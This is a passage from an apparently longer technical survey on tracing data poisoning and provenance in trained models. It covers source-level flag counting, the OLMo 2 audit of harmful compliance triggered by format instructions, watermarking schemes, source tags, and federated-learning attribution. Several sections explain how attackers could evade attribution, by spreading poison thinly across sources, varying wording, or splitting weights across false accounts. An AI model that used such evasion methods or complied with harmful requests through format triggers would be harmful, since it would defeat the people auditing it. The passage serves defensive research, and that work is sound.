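Mixing sources can cause a filter to flag clean records. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for datasets of images and text on data that contained no poison. The filter removed 5% to 10% of the records when a dataset came from a single source, and 20% when it combined several. Li and colleagues warn that such filters may remove different proportions of different sources, and that removing a contributor's data does not prove malicious intent.

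### Small sources and repeated tests

A ratio is a poor guide when the source is small. With 20 records and a 1% rate of flags, the expected count is 0.2, so two flagged records are enough for a ratio of 10. The probability of at least two is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

Any particular source is unlikely to reach a ratio of 10 by chance, but a company with 200 sources of this size should expect about three to do so. Another 33 or so would have one flagged record and a ratio of 5. If an investigator sorted the sources by ratio, tiny websites with no poisoned data would fill the top of the list.

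This is the *multiple comparisons* problem, in which the number of false alarms grows with the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of sources. To keep the risk of any false alarm among 200 sources below 5%, the investigator would accept only a result that chance produces at most 0.025% of the time. Meeting this standard would take four flagged records in a source of 20, or 77 in a source of 5,000.

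| Records in the source | Expected count | Flagged records needed | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 77 | 1.5 |

No single ratio would work as a threshold for both. The stricter standard would also cause the investigator to overlook a 20-record blog with three poisoned posts. Pooling small sources that have the same owner may help, if the provenance records name the owner.

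Choosing how many records to flag can also cause false alarms, because an investigator who tries several cut-offs and reports only the most striking result is more likely to report a chance finding. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* addressed this by counting sources at five cut-offs, from the top 50 documents to the top 500,000. Code sources other than StackExchange were about twice as common as expected at every cut-off up to 50,000.

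### The OLMo 2 audit

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, a language model released by the research institute Ai2, back to the sources of its training data. Ai2 publishes its models' training data and intermediate versions, so they could run the audit without first planting poisoned data.

The behaviour arose during *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a late stage of training. Each record in this stage is a *preference pair*, a prompt with two responses, one "accepted" and one "rejected". Training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. Ai2 generated the responses with a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o, one of the 20, grade them. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and Ai2 picked the rejected one at random from the others. The published dataset has 378,341 pairs.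 The source of each response is the model that wrote it.

#### The behaviour

Before DPO, the model refused almost all the harmful requests in the audit. Afterwards it still refused the plain requests, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction about format, such as "(no more than 50 words)". When asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, it complied in 95% of attempts with that word limit and in none without it.

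That prompt was an extreme case. Xiao and Aranguri collected 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a format instruction, then generated 100 responses to each. A language model judged 7.63% of the responses harmful. A person checked 500 of its verdicts and agreed with 90.6% of them. The rate of harmful responses was about 25% for the larger OLMo 2 32B.

The format instruction works much like a backdoor trigger, but nobody had inserted harmful examples on purpose. In some of the pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request while the rejected one refused, so training favoured compliance.

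The audit is weaker evidence that a developer could discover such a behaviour without knowing what to look for. The paper credits the discovery to a method that clusters test prompts with training pairs that produce similar activations. One cluster did match harmful requests to pairs that rewarded compliance. However, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a later account from Goodfire, where Aranguri works, says the team first noticed the behaviour in user prompts with a very specific format. It does not claim that clustering alone would find the behaviour again.

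#### Ranking the training pairs

To match the behaviour to training pairs, Xiao and Aranguri compared two differences in activations. The first is the *behaviour-change vector*:

v(behaviour) = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

Here p is a prompt, r₀ is the response before DPO (in this case a refusal), and r₁ is the response after DPO (a harmful answer). The term ā(p, r) is the average of one layer's activations over the tokens of a response r when the model reads it after p.

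The second is the *datapoint vector*, which does the same for a training pair with prompt q, accepted response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻:

v(pair) = ā(q, r⁺) − ā(q, r⁻)

The pre-DPO model computes all of these activations, even for the response that the later version wrote. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the behaviour-change vector. Suppose a model has only two activations and the behaviour-change vector is (3, 0). A pair that rewards compliance might have the vector (4, 0) and score 1. Switching that pair's labels would change its vector to (−4, 0) and its score to −1. A pair that only rewards longer answers might have the vector (0, 2) and score 0.

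Subtraction should also reduce confounding by subject matter. Both responses in a medical pair are about medicine, so much of what they share cancels out, and the score depends mainly on how the accepted response differs from the rejected one.

To get a vector for the general behaviour rather than for one prompt, the team generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept 150 that produced harmful responses only from the model after DPO and only with a format instruction. It then averaged their behaviour-change vectors at layer 20. When the team added twice this average to the earlier model's activations, the rate of harmful responses to prompts with a format instruction rose from 0% to 29%. The rate barely changed for harmful requests without a format instruction, so the vector seems to represent this behaviour more than harmfulness in general.

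#### Removing and switching pairs

The team compared this ranking with two others. The first used LESS, the gradient-based attribution method, adapted to preference pairs. For the second, a language model rated each response's toxicity, and the team ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. For each ranking, the team removed the top pairs or switched their accepted and rejected labels, then repeated the DPO training. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. The rate was 7.63% after training on the original data.

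| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Activations gave the best results with 30,000 pairs. Removing these pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, and switching their labels gave a 78% reduction. Removal had no noticeable effect on tests of mathematics and instruction-following, while switching labels lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to about 68%.

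The baselines did better when fewer pairs were removed or switched. With 3,000 pairs removed, the judge's ranking worked best, followed by LESS. With 12,000 removed, LESS and activations were tied within the margin of error. Switching 12,000 pairs chosen by activations helped less than switching 12,000 random pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient comparisons become noisy further down the list, which could explain why LESS got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 removals, but they did not test this.

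A developer looking for a source may care most about the short list, since those are the records a person could read. Activations were the weakest of the three methods on that list.

#### From pairs to the models that wrote them

For the source-level step, Xiao and Aranguri took the top 3,000 pairs and calculated what percentage of each model's accepted responses appeared among them. They did this for several rankings. The one that led to the best result was a variant of the activation method that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour-change vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. These are the four models with the highest percentages in that ranking, with expected counts and ratios calculated from the paper's figures:

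| Generating model | Accepted responses | In the top 3,000 | Expected count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-2.5-20B | 24,355 | 350 | 193 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 19,890 | 230 | 158 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 28,822 | 331 | 229 | 1.4 |
| InternLM-2.5-7B | 19,555 | 219 | 155 | 1.4 |

The excess is more than five standard deviations for each model, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Subject matter is also less likely to explain it than it was for websites, because Ai2 drew on the same pool of models for all its prompts. But the concentration is mild, since the four models wrote 38% of the accepted responses in the top 3,000 and the other sixteen wrote the rest.

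The team removed every pair in which either response came from one of the four, then retrained. The rate of harmful responses fell from 7.63% to 1.17%, a reduction of about 85%. This was better than any result from removing or switching individual pairs, and the mathematics score did not drop.

#### How much of the fall is due to the sources?

The appendix lists accepted responses but not the total number of pairs removed. The four models wrote 92,622 accepted responses, or 24% of the dataset, but the team also removed pairs in which one of them wrote only the rejected response. If the four models wrote a fifth of the rejected responses, as they would if 20 models were equally common, the team would have removed about 40% of the dataset.

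Xiao and Aranguri do not report a control that removes four randomly chosen models. Removing individual pairs at random had little effect, but they removed at most 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data, and a much larger random removal might do more. In the test with financial advice, deleting a random half of the data reduced harmful answers from 18.72% to 13.94%. That test used different data, so it cannot show how much of the fall in OLMo 2 came from training on fewer pairs.

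The results for the other rankings make this control more important:

| Ranking | Models removed | Their accepted responses | Harmful responses after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, highest of 150 | InternLM-2.5-20B and 7B, GPT-4o, Gemma-2-27B | 92,622 | 1.17% |
| Activations, average vector | InternLM-2.5-20B and 7B, Gemma-2-27B and 9B | 99,004 | 2.33% |
| Language-model judge | Yi-6B, Tulu-2-7B, Mistral-7B, MPT-7B | 32,099 | 3.03% |
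| LESS | InternLM-2.5-7B and 1.8B, Yi-6B and 34B | 49,159 | 3.28% |

Goodfire notes that each ranking picked a different set of models. None of the judge's four models were among the four picked by either activation ranking, yet removing the judge's four also cut harmful responses by more than half. Many of the 20 models may have supplied pairs that rewarded compliance, or removing almost any four models might have helped. Using the activation rankings also removed two or three times as many accepted responses as using the other two rankings, so part of their lead may come from the amount of data removed.

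Counting by generating model also leaves out the grader. A response that complied with a harmful request became the accepted one only because GPT-4o gave it the highest grade. GPT-4o graded every pair, so its over-representation ratio as a grader is exactly 1, whether or not it graded well. Switching the labels worked, which suggests that the grading was at least partly at fault. If Ai2 replaced the four models but kept the same grading rules, the new models' harmful answers could still get the highest grades.

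### Poison spread across many sources

An attacker can defeat per-source counts by spreading the poisoned records across many sources. In the example with 200 sources, 250 poisoned records would add about one to each. If every source had 5,000 records, the expected number flagged per source would rise from 50 to about 51, far too small a change to notice against a standard deviation of 7.

Even a search that flagged all 250 poisoned records and nothing else could mislead an investigator. If the attacker had scattered the records at random across the 200 source websites, one or two sites would contain five or more by chance, at least four times the average. The investigator might blame those sites, although the attacker had not singled them out.

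The attacker would not have to use all 200 sources. With ten poisoned records in each of 25 sources, each of those sources would have about 60 flagged records, and usually none would reach the threshold of 77. A more precise search that flagged only one clean record in 10,000 would average 0.5 false alarms per source, so ten poisoned records in one source would be obvious.

The automated comments that Graf and colleagues studied could spread poison in this way.

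*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves that a learner with enough data can succeed if fewer than half of its sources are manipulated. It also proves that merging all the sources before applying a robust training method cannot give this guarantee. The learner therefore needs to know which records came from the same source. A source counts as manipulated even if an attacker has changed only one record in it, so the guarantee does not apply when an attacker has put a poisoned comment on every website.

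The number of records per source matters too. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied how accurately a learner can estimate how often each possible value occurs when a fraction ε of its sources is malicious. If each source supplies k records and the honest sources all follow the same distribution, the smallest achievable error is proportional to

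ε / √k

If 10% of sources are malicious, this expression is 0.1 when each source contributes one record and 0.01 when each contributes a hundred. Grouping records by source therefore doesn't help when each source contributes only one. The same is largely true when an attacker posts 250 comments from 250 new accounts.

#### Grouping by another field

The investigator can group the records by another provenance field, such as the account or the date, instead of by website. Suppose the million records are spread evenly over 500 weeks. The expected count of flagged records is 20 per week. If the attacker posted all 250 poisoned comments in one week, that week would have about 270 flagged records, and the investigator could look for what those records had in common.

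The investigator could also record which part of a page each piece of text came from. If all 250 poisoned records came from comment sections, that would suggest how the poisoned text entered the dataset, even if no single website was the source. The company could then discard comments and keep the articles.

These searches can miss an attacker who spreads the comments over 100 weeks, because the two or three added each week would disappear among the false alarms. The attacker can also often get new accounts easily. Comment sections may also be flagged for innocent reasons, such as slang or spam, so the investigator would have to compare a suspected section with others.

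Every additional field also means more tests. *Sketching Linear Classifiers over Data Streams* describes how to search for combinations of attributes, which would let an investigator find a website that was poisoned only in March. But 200 sources and 60 months make 12,000 slices, each with about 83 records if they are equal in size. Even without any poison, about 120 slices would have at least four flagged records, and four is nearly five times the number expected in a slice.

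#### Grouping by shared content

Another option is to look for something the flagged records share before considering where they came from. As part of its filtering, TraceGuard lists suspicious examples and looks for short pieces of text that are common on the list but rare in the whole dataset. It can then select every example that contains one of these pieces, whatever its source. In the chatbot example, this could connect poisoned documents from 200 websites by the SUDO string they share.

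Across 19 attacks, the complete TraceGuard method found an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean ones. It was less effective when the attacker varied the wording. With two alternative phrasings, it found only 12.67% of the poisoned examples in one attack, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. In another attack, altering both the images and the text reduced the share of poisoned examples found to 1%, but it also weakened the attack, whose success rate without any defence fell from 87.4% to 8.07%.

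In tests of one attack at different poisoning rates, TraceGuard also missed the poison whenever it made up less than 5% of the data. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study made up a far smaller share.

If the grouping succeeds, the developer can delete the poisoned records without identifying a source. But the developer may still have no website to block before the next crawl, and would then have to filter new data for the same pattern, which the attacker could change.

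## Making a model carry or report the origin of its data

Counting flagged records by source works only if the developer knows where each record came from. That information may be missing, or the attacker may have spread the poison so thinly across websites that none stands out. The developer might then look for evidence of origin in the trained model. Training leaves a few traces of origin even if the developer did nothing to prepare for it. Researchers have also planted marks in data, taught a model to name its sources, and logged each record's effect on the model during training.

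### Traces that training leaves unaided

#### When the model learned a name

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found in *Fresh in memory* that a language model's activations on a name can show roughly when the name first appeared in training. They took simple facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up string such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not recognise anyone from pretraining. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on one group after another. Afterwards, they asked the model a question it had not seen in training, such as what "sjdhf" means, and saved its activations.

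The average activations for the six groups lay along a straight line in the order of training. To see whether the activations for a single name also indicated when the model had trained on it, the team trained a probe, a classifier that takes activations as input, on 80% of the names and tested it on the rest. It distinguished names in the first group from names in the last more than 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially early ones.

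A name's position on the line mostly reflects when it last appeared in training. Retraining the model on an old group moved that group to the recent end. But giving one group 15 passes instead of five also moved it in that direction, so a name that appeared very often could look more recent than it is.

Suppose the chatbot company had fine-tuned its model in two rounds, with a different contractor for each. The engineers could train a probe on names they know came from one round or the other, then apply it to the activations for the SUDO string. If the result were clear, they would know which contractor's data to search first. This use is untested, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues worked with names in simple questions and did not plant any triggers.

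The method would probably not help with pretraining data, because developers usually shuffle it, which leaves no order to detect. When the team mixed all six groups from the start, the probes did no better than guessing. Later training on mixed data also weakens an existing trace. After 30 more passes over all the groups mixed together, the probe's accuracy for the first and last groups dropped to about 63%.

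The trace is also tied more to the name than to any record that contained it. In another experiment, every name appeared in two training stages, with different questions in each. Probes identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that signal. An investigator might therefore learn when a trigger entered the model but not which documents contained it.

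Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same ordering in models from the Qwen2.5 family and in Llama 3.1 8B, where a probe separated the first and last groups about 85% of the time. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the ordering. They describe their data as relatively toy, and they tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

#### What a narrow dataset was about

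Fine-tuning can also leave a trace of its subject matter, which an investigator can read without seeing the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run 10,000 ordinary web texts through both versions and save a middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
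2. Subtract the old activations from the new ones and average the differences at each position.
3. Insert the average difference into the model's activations on a short neutral prompt, and see which words it then predicts.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday questions, and read the answers.

The differences revealed the topic of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, step 3 produced words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". In step 4, the researchers asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it wrote about doubling one's returns.

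The method even worked on a model that had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, where a text search for cats would have found nothing. The words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely predictions.

The team then tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It gave the words and answers from steps 3 and 4 to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the words and answers. The standard for success was fairly low. If a model had learned false facts about baking cakes, for example, the agent only had to identify the topic. It scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models.

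These results depend on a fine-tuning dataset whose records all have something in common. Minder and colleagues think that the model overfits, so its predictions favour the shared topic whatever the input. To check this, they took the part of the activations that carried the difference between the original and fine-tuned models and replaced it with the original model's values. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their fine-tuning data, while two of the three did better on ordinary text.

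Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 web documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents reduced it substantially, and when 40,000 were added, no agent's average score was above 2 out of 5. In one small Llama model, 4,000 were enough to remove the trace, though that model also learned less of the false information. Fine-tuning on the broad mixture of data used to make a chat model left little or no trace.

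This method would probably reveal nothing about the 250 poisoned documents among the chatbot's ten million, because they are close to the opposite of a narrow dataset. It suits a company that has bought a fine-tuned model from a contractor, can get the version from before fine-tuning, and wants to check whether the contractor trained on an undisclosed topic. The company would still need other evidence to learn where the contractor got the data.

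### Marks planted in the data

The owner of a dataset can leave a stronger trace by altering the data before anyone trains on it. The developer trains as usual, and the owner later tests the model for the trace.

#### Radioactive data

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) designed such a mark for image classifiers in *Radioactive data*. A classifier's last layer scores how well an image fits each class by multiplying the image's activations by that class's list of weights, w. The data's owner chooses a secret random direction u for each class and very slightly changes the pixels of some of that class's images so that their activations move towards u. The images look the same and keep their correct labels. Because the shift goes together with the class label, training turns w slightly towards u.

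The owner can test for this by measuring the cosine similarity between w and u. If the network never trained on the marked images, u has no connection with w. The similarity then behaves like that of a vector and a random direction, with an average of 0 and a variance of

1 / d

where d is the number of activations. With 400 activations, the standard deviation is 0.05. A similarity of 0.2 would be four standard deviations above the average, which chance produces about three times in 100,000. This probability is the test's *p-value*.

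Each class has its own secret direction and so gives its own p-value. The owner combines them with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

Z = −2 Σ log pᵢ

A large Z means that more classes have low p-values than chance would explain. Two classes with p-values of 5% each, for example, have a combined p-value of about 1.7%. Weak evidence from many classes can therefore add up to strong evidence about the whole dataset.

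A network trained from scratch arranges its activations differently from the network the owner used to make the marks, so u does not point in a meaningful direction in the new network. To correct for this, the owner runs ordinary images through both networks and fits a linear formula that converts one set of activations into the other. The test then compares w and u after the conversion.

Sablayrolles and colleagues used ResNet-18, a small image network, to make their marks, and then trained other types of network on ImageNet. The table shows the p-values rounded to the nearest power of ten.

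| Network | 1% of images marked | 2% marked | 5% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| DenseNet-121 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴¹ |
| VGG-16 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹³ |

Marking 1% of ImageNet, about 13,000 images, made no noticeable difference to the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Two networks trained without marked images had p-values of 15% and 51%, consistent with chance. The test was weaker on Places205, a collection of pictures of places, where the team reported confident detection when at least 10% of the images were marked.

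An owner who cannot inspect the network's weights can check whether it makes smaller errors on marked images than on unmarked ones. This worked only when at least 20% of the training data was marked. If the network outputs its full list of class probabilities, the owner can instead train a copy to imitate them and test the copy's weights. This detected the mark when 2% of the data was marked.

#### Data isotopes

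Someone who posts holiday photographs online controls far less than 1% of a large dataset and usually cannot see a company's model weights. Wenger, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs*, designed a mark for this situation. The user blends an unrelated picture into some of their photographs:

marked photograph = α × mark + (1 − α) × original

α sets how visible the mark is. If a face-recognition company trains on these photographs, its network will associate the mark with the user's name. Adding the mark to a picture of someone else will then raise the probability the network gives the user's name, perhaps from 1% to 10%. The network's top answer does not have to change, which is the main difference from a backdoor.

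To test a network, the user takes 250 pictures of other people and makes two copies of each. One copy gets the user's mark, and the other gets a similar mark that the user has never published. The user submits all the copies and, for each pair, subtracts the probability of their name on the second copy from the probability on the first. A paired t-test then measures whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce:

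t = average difference ÷ (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, an average difference of 2 percentage points and a standard deviation of 10 points, t would be 0.02 ÷ (0.1 / √250), or about 3.2. A value that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The unpublished mark is a control, because some pictures would alter the network's answers even if it had never trained on them. The team repeated the test five times and counted a detection only if most of the results were significant.

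On FaceScrub, a dataset of photographs of 530 people, marks were detectable when α was at least 0.4 and the user had marked at least 15% of their photographs. A mark that strong is visible, and Wenger and colleagues assume that people who care about privacy will accept it. In another experiment, 20 of the 65 people in a face dataset each marked a tenth of their photographs. The test detected every mark at an α of 0.4 and none at 0.3.

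False alarms were rare in most of these experiments, but on a network for traffic signs the test wrongly detected a mark 40% of the time. Wenger and colleagues also report 97% detection accuracy on ImageNet and 89% on models trained through Vertex AI, Google's commercial service.

#### What a detected mark proves

A detected mark shows that a developer used the marked data, but not that the data did harm. If all 400 of the chatbot's sources had marked their documents, a perfect test would find all 400 marks. This would only confirm the list of sources already in the company's records, and the engineers would still not know which source had taught the chatbot to produce gibberish.

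Marks are more useful when a developer doubts those records. Suppose a contractor says it wrote all of its examples, and the company fine-tunes a model on nothing else. If a test finds the mark of a photo-sharing site in that model, the contractor probably copied from the site. The company would also need a different kind of mark for the chatbot, because both methods work on images sorted into classes.

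Marking data can also make an honest source look like an attacker. A radioactive image, like a clean-label poison, is correctly labelled but altered to change the trained model. Sablayrolles and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing the activations would probably reveal the direction of the mark. The marks add variance along one direction, which is how the spectral signatures method detects poison. A developer scanning for backdoors might therefore flag these images, find that they all came from one photographer, and block that photographer, who only wanted to know who was using the pictures.

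### Source tags taught to the model

A developer who controls the training can teach the model to name a source along with each response. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, gave every dataset its own tag, a new token added to the model's vocabulary. They used each training record in two forms:

| Mode | Input | Output the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Prompt | Response |
| Debug | Debug marker, then the prompt | Response, then the tag of the record's dataset |

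Training minimises the combined prediction error:

L = L(standard) + β L(debug)

The number β sets how much weight the debug form gets. After training, ordinary users see only the response, while a developer who puts the debug marker before a prompt also gets a tag. The marker works as a backdoor trigger that the developer planted.

The team trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B on five datasets, using instruction tuning for the first four in the table and a later stage of reinforcement learning for WMDP. The team measured how often the tag was correct for prompts outside the training data. For comparison, it trained a separate language model with 1 billion parameters to classify the responses by dataset.

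| Dataset | Content | DebugLM: Llama / Qwen | 1B classifier: Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Questions about invented authors | 98.6% / 91.7% | 99.0% / 98.0% |
| ChatDoctor | Medical questions | 97.5% / 98.0% | 99.8% / 99.3% |
| BeaverTails | Harmful requests and responses | 98.6% / 98.5% | 98.9% / 99.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 84.8% / 90.2% | 92.1% / 96.3% |
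| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to weapons | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Average | | 95.9% / 95.7% | 98.0% / 98.6% |

The classifier did slightly better, although it received only the response while DebugLM also had the prompt. Even ROUGE-L, which finds the training response with the longest matching sequence of words, averaged about 94%. DebugLM's main advantage in this test was convenience. It did not need a second model in memory, and on a sample of TOFU questions with Llama, it took 1.46 seconds to produce the response and tag, compared with 1.56 seconds to produce a response and then run the classifier.

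#### Does the tag report influence or topic?

The classifier was a separate model with no access to the larger model's weights or activations. It could only have learned what text from each dataset looks like, and that was enough for 98% accuracy. A high score on this test is therefore not evidence that DebugLM's tag identifies the data responsible for a response.

Each record's tag is the name of the dataset it came from, regardless of how much that record changed the model. The training objective therefore does not require the model to track which records influenced it. For example, the model can predict the tag correctly by recognising a medical question and naming the medical dataset.

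Mo and colleagues ran two tests to show that the tags depend on more than writing style. In one, they turned questions from ChatDoctor and TruthfulQA into multiple-choice questions and told the model to answer with a single letter. DebugLM's accuracy stayed high, while the comparison methods failed, scoring close to zero on TruthfulQA. But those methods received only the response, and a single letter is not enough to identify a dataset, whereas DebugLM also had the question. The result shows that DebugLM's tags do not depend on the form of the answer, but a classifier given the question might have done just as well.

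In the other test, the team asked new questions about TOFU's invented authors. A language model first broke each author's profile into separate facts, then wrote questions that combined them in new ways. DebugLM gave the correct tag every time. The tags are therefore unlikely to depend on the wording of the training questions. They could still depend on the topic, because the new questions were about authors who appeared in only one of the five datasets.

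DebugLM also did better than the comparison methods with more detailed tags, both when each of 199 TOFU authors had a separate tag and when 14 tags marked different kinds of harmful content. But these tags correspond to differences in subject matter, so the results don't show whether the model learned the source of its data or only the topic.

A better test would use two sources on the same subject, only one of which taught the unwanted behaviour. For example, two medical forums might discuss the same drug, but only forum 31 would give a dangerous dose. If the model repeated that dose and added forum 31's tag, recognising the drug could not explain why it chose that tag, since both forums discuss the drug. The developer could then repeat the experiment with the dangerous dose in the other forum instead, to check that the tag changed too.

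#### Tags and poisoned sources

None of the five datasets was deliberately poisoned. BeaverTails contains harmful material, but the material is overt, appears throughout the dataset, and has no trigger. The experiments therefore do not show whether DebugLM would help the chatbot engineers.

It might help if all 250 poisoned documents came from forum 31. The debug form of those documents would train the model to put forum 31's tag after the gibberish, and no other source would train it to put a different tag there. A small number of poisoned documents was enough to teach the model the gibberish but might not be enough to teach it the tag.

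If the documents came from 200 websites, the model would have 200 competing tags for the same behaviour. Mo and colleagues tested a much easier case, with questions that required facts from two sources. They generated ten responses to each question and checked whether both tags appeared at least once. With Llama, both tags appeared 99.6% of the time. This fell to 82.1% when they reduced the randomness so that the model nearly always chose its most likely output. Ten responses could not show all 200 tags, but a developer with access to the model could read the probability of every tag directly.

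The tags also allow a quick repair. The team trained the models to refuse a question if the developer put a dataset's tag before it and the question belonged to that dataset. The models refused nearly all such questions and almost no others. If the tags follow topics, however, blocking forum 31 might also make the chatbot refuse harmless questions about the forum's usual subjects.

Developers have to assign the tags before training, so they cannot use the method on a finished model without training it again. This training may also reduce general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama's score fell from 58.6% to 52.1% after the training, and Qwen's fell from 70.1% to 68.7%. That comparison does not separate the effect of the tags from that of fine-tuning on the five datasets. Mo and colleagues also warn of "tag spoofing", in which someone fine-tunes a model to give false tags.

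### Logs kept during training

A developer can avoid asking the model about its sources by recording what each training record does to the weights at the time. In the simplest form of training, the model processes a batch of B records and changes its weights by

Δw = −(η / B) Σ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of record i and η is the size of the step. Since the change is a sum, the developer can separate out each record's part. Suppose a batch has four records, their gradients for one weight are 0.1, −0.1, 0 and −2, and η is 0.1. The weight rises by 0.05. The first two records cancel each other out, so the whole change comes from the fourth.

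*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) uses records of this kind to detect clean-label backdoors. It tracks how each training example affects the weights over time and flags high-risk examples for removal. The idea comes from dynamic taint tracking, a security technique that follows untrusted data through a running program by marking everything the data affects. The approach makes sense for clean-label attacks, because a poisoned picture with a correct label can look harmless but still affect the weights in unusual ways.

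*Try to poison my deep learning data* describes TellTale, a system that also follows examples through training. It converts each example's training trajectory into a spectrum, which separates slow variations from fast ones. The spectra of poisoned and clean examples differ in ways that are not apparent in the original trajectories. The method does not need any data already known to be clean.

A developer can use a log to identify a harmful record only if they started keeping the log before the attack. They also need a provenance record to trace the harmful record to a website.

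#### Federated learning

In *federated learning*, several participants, called clients, train a model together without sharing their data. A server sends each client the current model. The clients train their copies on their own data and return only the new weights. The server combines these weights, usually by averaging them, and sends out the result for another round.

The server never receives the training records, so it cannot trace a failure to one of them. It can still look for a responsible client, because it can match each set of weights to the client that sent it. CalTrain, by contrast, collected the encrypted records on one server and could compute a fingerprint for each.

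*TraceFL* (2023) describes a way to find the clients behind a particular prediction, for networks that classify images or text:

1. Run the input through the shared model and identify the neurons that most influenced the prediction, using their activations, their gradients and the layers they are in. A neuron here is the unit that computes one activation.
2. Work out how much each client contributed to each of those neurons.
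3. Add up the contributions to get a total for each client.

A simplified version of the toy review network illustrates these steps. Its third activation is h₃ = max(0, 4x₃ − 1), where x₃ is 1 if the odd string is present. Suppose the weight of 4 is the average of weights sent by four clients:

| Client | Weight on x₃ | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6% |
| B | 1 | 6% |
| C | 1 | 6% |
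| D | 13 | 81% |

The complaint that contains the string gets a favourable verdict because h₃ is 3 and adds 6 to its score. Client D supplied 81% of the weight behind that activation, so D is the main suspect. Without the string, the same complaint gives an h₃ of 0, and D's large weight has no effect on the verdict. The investigator can therefore use the activations to see which of a client's weights mattered for a particular prediction.

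#### Participants can influence their own scores

Clients can manipulate a score that the server computes from the weights they send. If client D had sent a weight of 1 like the others, its share would have been 25%. It raised that share to 81% by sending 13, and the server cannot check whether D's data justified the larger weight. A client might do this deliberately if the project paid participants according to their measured contribution.

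An attacker who wants to avoid blame can split the attack between several accounts. In the toy network, they could replace client D with three accounts that each send a weight of 7. The average of the six weights would still be 4, so the string would have the same effect, but each account's share would be only 29%. With more honest clients and more false accounts, each share would be smaller still.

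The server could check a suspect by leaving out its weights and repeating the prediction. Without the original client D, the weight on x₃ falls to 1, h₃ becomes 0, and the complaint correctly gets an unfavourable verdict of −2. Leaving out one of the three false accounts lowers the weight only to 3.4. The verdict is then still favourable, at 2.8, so an investigator who tested the accounts one at a time would clear all three.

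## Whether the located data caused the behaviour

Even if the flagged records match a bad behaviour and come mostly from one website, they may not have caused it. A record *resembles* a behaviour if its text or activations are similar to those of the bad output. A record *taught* the behaviour if the model would have behaved differently without it, or without the group of records it belongs to. The security blog that quotes the SUDO string as a warning resembles the poisoned documents but did not teach the chatbot to produce gibberish. The lists of numbers taught one fine-tuned model to prefer cats, although they did not mention cats.

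The fourth claim is that removing the suspected source removes the behaviour. Similar activations are evidence of resemblance, so an investigator needs a separate test of what the model learned from the records.

### Decoys that share a topic

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether attribution methods can tell a document that contains an answer from one that only covers the same topic. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, with five short questions about each. They also made paraphrases and decoys of the articles. A decoy keeps an article's topic, names and style but omits or changes the facts that answer the questions. For example, if an article said that an invented composer died in a fire, its decoy might describe the same composer without mentioning her death.

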